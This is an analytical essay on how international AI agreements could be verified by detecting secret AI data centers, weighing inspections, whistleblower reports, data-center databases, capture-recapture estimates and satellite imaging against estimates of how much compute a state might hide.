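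Inspection is the strongest of these tests because inspectors can look at the chips and ask what they are being used for. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, and six include challenge inspections, which are visits to a site that another party suspects. A country might refuse to let the inspectors in, but Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat refusal as a violation, as nuclear treaties sometimes do.

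Inspections are hard to use widely. With the original test, inspectors would visit about 21 sites to find one secret data center, and the owners of the 20 innocent sites might worry about their trade secrets. An article in War on the Rocks argues that each step toward greater certainty may expose valuable information, while limiting that exposure leaves doubts that opponents of an agreement can exploit. Weak remote tests are still useful even when they can't settle a case, because good remote evidence could reduce the number of visits.

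Human sources may be better at distinguishing a secret data center from an ordinary one. Baker and colleagues rank whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence among their six main ways to verify an agreement, and treat satellite images as a less robust supplement. Suppose a secret site has a 30 percent chance of producing a credible whistleblower, and an ordinary site has a 0.1 percent chance of producing a false report. A report then multiplies the odds that the site is secret by 300. For a site that has already set off the alarm, the chance that it is secret rises from 4.5 to 93 percent. But 70 percent of secret sites would produce no whistleblower, so the lack of a report would be only weak evidence that a site is ordinary.

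### Uncatalogued doesn't mean hidden

Public databases leave out too much to serve as a ready-made register. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 percent of computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 percent, based on a comparison with the total from chip sales as of December 3, 2026.

Between 21 and 70 percent of the capacity is therefore missing from the database. The sites it lists have a little over 15 GW of IT power. If the missing chips use about as much power per unit of computing as the chips at those sites, they account for roughly 18 GW (range about 4 to 35 GW). Even 4 GW is enough for several of the world's largest campuses.

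Most of this capacity is probably not hidden. Epoch AI gives priority to large sites and generally leaves out those that opened before 2024. It also says that many data centers below 100 MW are missing and could add up to a significant amount of computing. An alarm that went off for every AI site outside the database would mostly find older or smaller data centers that Epoch AI had not yet added.

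The database's growth supports this explanation. When it launched in November 2025, its 13 large American sites accounted for about 15 percent of global AI computing, according to Epoch AI. A year later it had nearly 100 sites and roughly three times the coverage. Some of the added sites were new, but many were existing ones found through further research. While looking for one of Meta's sites in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, the researchers came across Amazon and Microsoft data centers that hadn't been hidden.

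Other databases are much larger. SynMax says it tracks 886 data center campuses, about nine times as many, though its list isn't limited to AI and includes unfinished projects. Combining several databases would considerably reduce the number of unexplained sites.

It might seem possible to estimate how many sites are still missing by comparing two lists. Ecologists use this method to count fish. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose one list has 100 data centers, another has 800, and 95 appear on both:

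estimated total = 100 × 800 ÷ 95 = 842

The two lists together contain 805 different sites, so about 37 would be missing from both. But the method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a site more likely to be on the other. Researchers often start from the same news stories and company announcements, so they tend to find the same sites and overlook the same ones. The true number missing could be much higher than 37, and both lists are most likely to miss secret sites.

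### Can a very large site stay unnoticed?

Epoch AI thinks companies and governments would find it very hard to hide a gigawatt-scale AI data center. The cooling equipment has to stand outside, where satellites can photograph it, and construction takes thousands of people from many organizations. OpenAI's data center in Abilene had around 3,000 workers on site in July 2025. Epoch AI concludes that people who compare AI development to the secret Manhattan Project underestimate how visible AI development is.

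This is convincing for the location of a site. The Manhattan Project shows that a huge workforce can keep a project out of the newspapers, but its opponents had no satellites to look for the factories in Tennessee and Washington State. A government today could hardly build a gigawatt campus where nobody could photograph it.

Scher and Thiergart rate satellite monitoring of data center construction as highly feasible within a year, but they think images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other kinds and may not always distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings. They suggest thermal images could help, because a data center's temperature may stay within a narrow range all day. Ordinary data centers also run day and night, so a steady temperature would again be more useful for ruling out offices than for identifying a secret project.

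Epoch AI and skeptics of verification therefore disagree less than they seem to. Epoch AI mainly addresses whether outsiders would see a very large site, while the skeptics doubt that outsiders would know it was forbidden or could find smaller ones. Few other sites would look like a 1 GW site, so investigators could inspect them all, but at 10 MW there are too many for that to be easy.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators to find most sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody deliberately conceals them. They can't rule out that concealment could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. They say this part of their analysis is very uncertain and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than published research describes.

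Past success at finding data centers is weak evidence about how easily outsiders could find secret ones. Nearly all the data centers that outsiders have studied belong to companies that announced them, applied for permits or made no effort to avoid attention. Epoch AI expects to miss some sites too obscure to appear in news, rumors or other databases. An analyst who finds dozens of sites with the help of such sources can't calculate from those finds the chance of finding a site with no public record, because the sites that everyone missed can't be counted.

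The AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios about advanced AI, proposed the agreement known as Plan A. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the group thinks the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. Giant data centers would be hard to hide, and investigators could trace most other chips through the customer records of manufacturers such as Nvidia and TSMC. The estimate therefore depends heavily on paperwork and cooperation as well as satellite images.

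The remaining share could still be a large amount of computing. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by a member of the project, quotes its estimate that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing (80 percent confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes that China starts a year before the deal and that both sides are competent. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, more than any AI data center in Epoch AI's database has today. That would be at most 1.4 percent of the total only if the world had more than 100 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI says customers had received roughly 15 million by late 2025.

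The post's author says the median doesn't yet allow for the chance that someone finds the project later. The author adds that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain, so the range is better read as an informed guess than a measurement.

Rodriguez and Cox report a more reassuring argument, that a covert project would have too little computing to keep up with open ones. Missing a small site might then do limited harm. That depends on how much computing a dangerous project needs, which Koopmanschap and Barten expect to fall as algorithms improve. If the requirement fell from 10,000 H100-equivalents to 1,000, investigators would have to search among hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, where nearly all their alarms would be false.
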